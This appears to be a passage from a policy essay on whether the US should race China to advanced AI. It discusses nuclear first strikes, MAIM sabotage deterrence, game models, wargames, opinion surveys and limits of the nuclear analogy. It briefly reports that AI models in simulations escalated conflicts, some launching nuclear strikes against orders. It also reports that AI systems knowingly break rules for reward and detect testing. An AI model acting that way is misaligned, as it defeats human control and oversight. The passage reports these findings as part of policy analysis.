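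To escape this, the winner would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at the same moment, using thousands of pieces of equipment in an operation nobody could rehearse. Suppose a rival has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The rival can also add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, and send missiles along randomly changing paths. As a last resort, it can smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities.

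Like Jeffrey Ding, Fearon expects a delay between a new idea and its use by armed forces. But he grants that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that a one-sided advantage in hacking could greatly help conventional operations, at least for a time. He is more worried about AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons.

The obvious objection is that a superintelligence might find methods nobody has imagined. Fearon replies that if we can imagine it having any power at all, there is no point in racing either, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses once were. I agree, but Fearon's reply is still a good argument against racing. Rendall and colleagues also warn that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could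 make leaders quick to fire in a crisis.

Fearon argues persuasively that the winner of an AI race could not soon conquer a nuclear power. For a government that mainly fears conquest, this raises r and so lowers the risk it can justify taking to race. His argument is much weaker against Anthropic's fears about repression and cyber attacks, because a government can carry out both without an invasion or a first strike.

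### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists who do expect a decisive advantage want each side to threaten the other's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". Schmidt had chaired Congress's commission on AI, and Wang was then running Scale AI. Under MAIM, no state would try to dominate the world through AI, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by secretly spoiling a training run or, at the extreme, by attacking data centres.

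Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage would have to come before the danger was certain, based on evidence about AI progress that experts already interpret differently. It might also only delay the rival, since a lab can store copies of a model in several places. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the basic threat is not credible without nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing, though they think it might take the risk if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly.

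In the first model in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China would grow fastest by co-operating, but they end up sabotaging each other. Hendrycks and his co-authors, by contrast, hope that the threat of sabotage will be enough to prevent it. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes to Root's model makes the competition worse. Co-operation becomes possible only when he adds dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

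Neither result is a good reason for an American crash programme. If MAIM works, the programme invites an attack that stops it, and if MAIM fails, trying to enforce it could start a war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to avoid disaster whoever gets to AGI first, by making its AI industry more resilient and learning to counter an enemy's AI weapons. This would not win a race, but it is the kind of alternative that premise 5 requires advocates to consider, and it should alarm a rival less than a bid for dominance would.

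### Games and surveys

Exercises let people respond in ways that a modeller did not plan for. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies. After 43 games over four years, some of its designers and facilitators reported in 2024 that races were destabilising, that players repeatedly made international agreements but struggled to keep them robust, and that cyber security was very important. These are the impressions of people who already worried about AI risk. How dangerous racing is in the game also depends partly on its rules, so the games are better evidence that agreements are hard to keep than that a race would end in disaster.

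In RAND's Day After AGI series of exercises, participants act as the president's senior national security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis that is also a sign of much bigger changes to come. Such exercises can reveal what officials have failed to prepare for, but they provide little evidence of how likely the crisis is.

Researchers have also put AI models in charge of imaginary countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which all five models tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. Better reasoning did not solve the problem. All these models are now old, and simulated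 strikes have no real consequences, but the results are still a reason to keep people in charge of such decisions, which a race would make harder. Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other before anyone can stop them.

There is less evidence on how talk of a race affects public opinion. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans and randomly assigned them different arguments about an AI arms race with China. On average, people weakly agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to co-operate with China. Those who had read about the dangers of a race preferred co-operation to investment. But everyone had first read that a race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how the word "race" itself affects opinion.

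More recently, a Future of Life Institute poll cited by Roussel and colleagues found that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The result does not show how many would still want to wait if they thought China was going ahead with development.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about governing AI. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. These differences matter a great deal for arms-race arguments.

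Nuclear weapons have only a military purpose, whereas AI also helps doctors, programmers and scientists. Hatz finds that, for this reason, scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, though competition in military AI may be one. People would therefore lose far more from a halt to AI than from a halt to building warheads.

Governments ran the nuclear programmes, but private companies lead in AI. A president could cut an order for missiles, but would need laws or agreements that bind companies to cancel one of their models. Fujimoto and Benz relay a warning that firms competing for first place may undervalue the national interest.

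Theft is also a bigger problem for AI than it was for the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a bomb design, but they still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals a finished AI model needs only enough chips to run it. Brundage cited a RAND finding that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers. If that is still true, China might steal the system that an American crash programme was meant to build first.

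Verification was easier for missiles than it is for AI because inspectors could measure physical things. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can yet show what an AI model will do. Brundage suggests checking the chips instead. Each chip can do only a limited number of calculations, so inspectors could ask the owner of a large cluster to account for how it was used. This would work only for the biggest projects, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better methods will eventually let people build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware.

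Nuclear history also casts doubt on Aschenbrenner's proposal to negotiate from a lead. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control through the Baruch Plan. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The same study argues that the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable. China might likewise reject AI safety rules that kept it in second place.

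Loss of control is the largest difference between AI and nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon does not make plans or copy itself, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward, and can often tell when someone is testing them. They want the United States to share what it learns about preventing loss of control, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety, which Hatz summarises, suggests that such sharing gets harder as the technology becomes more complex, because the two sides have to work closely together and risk exposing secrets. Sharing methods for making AI obey its owners may also make a rival's military AI more useful.
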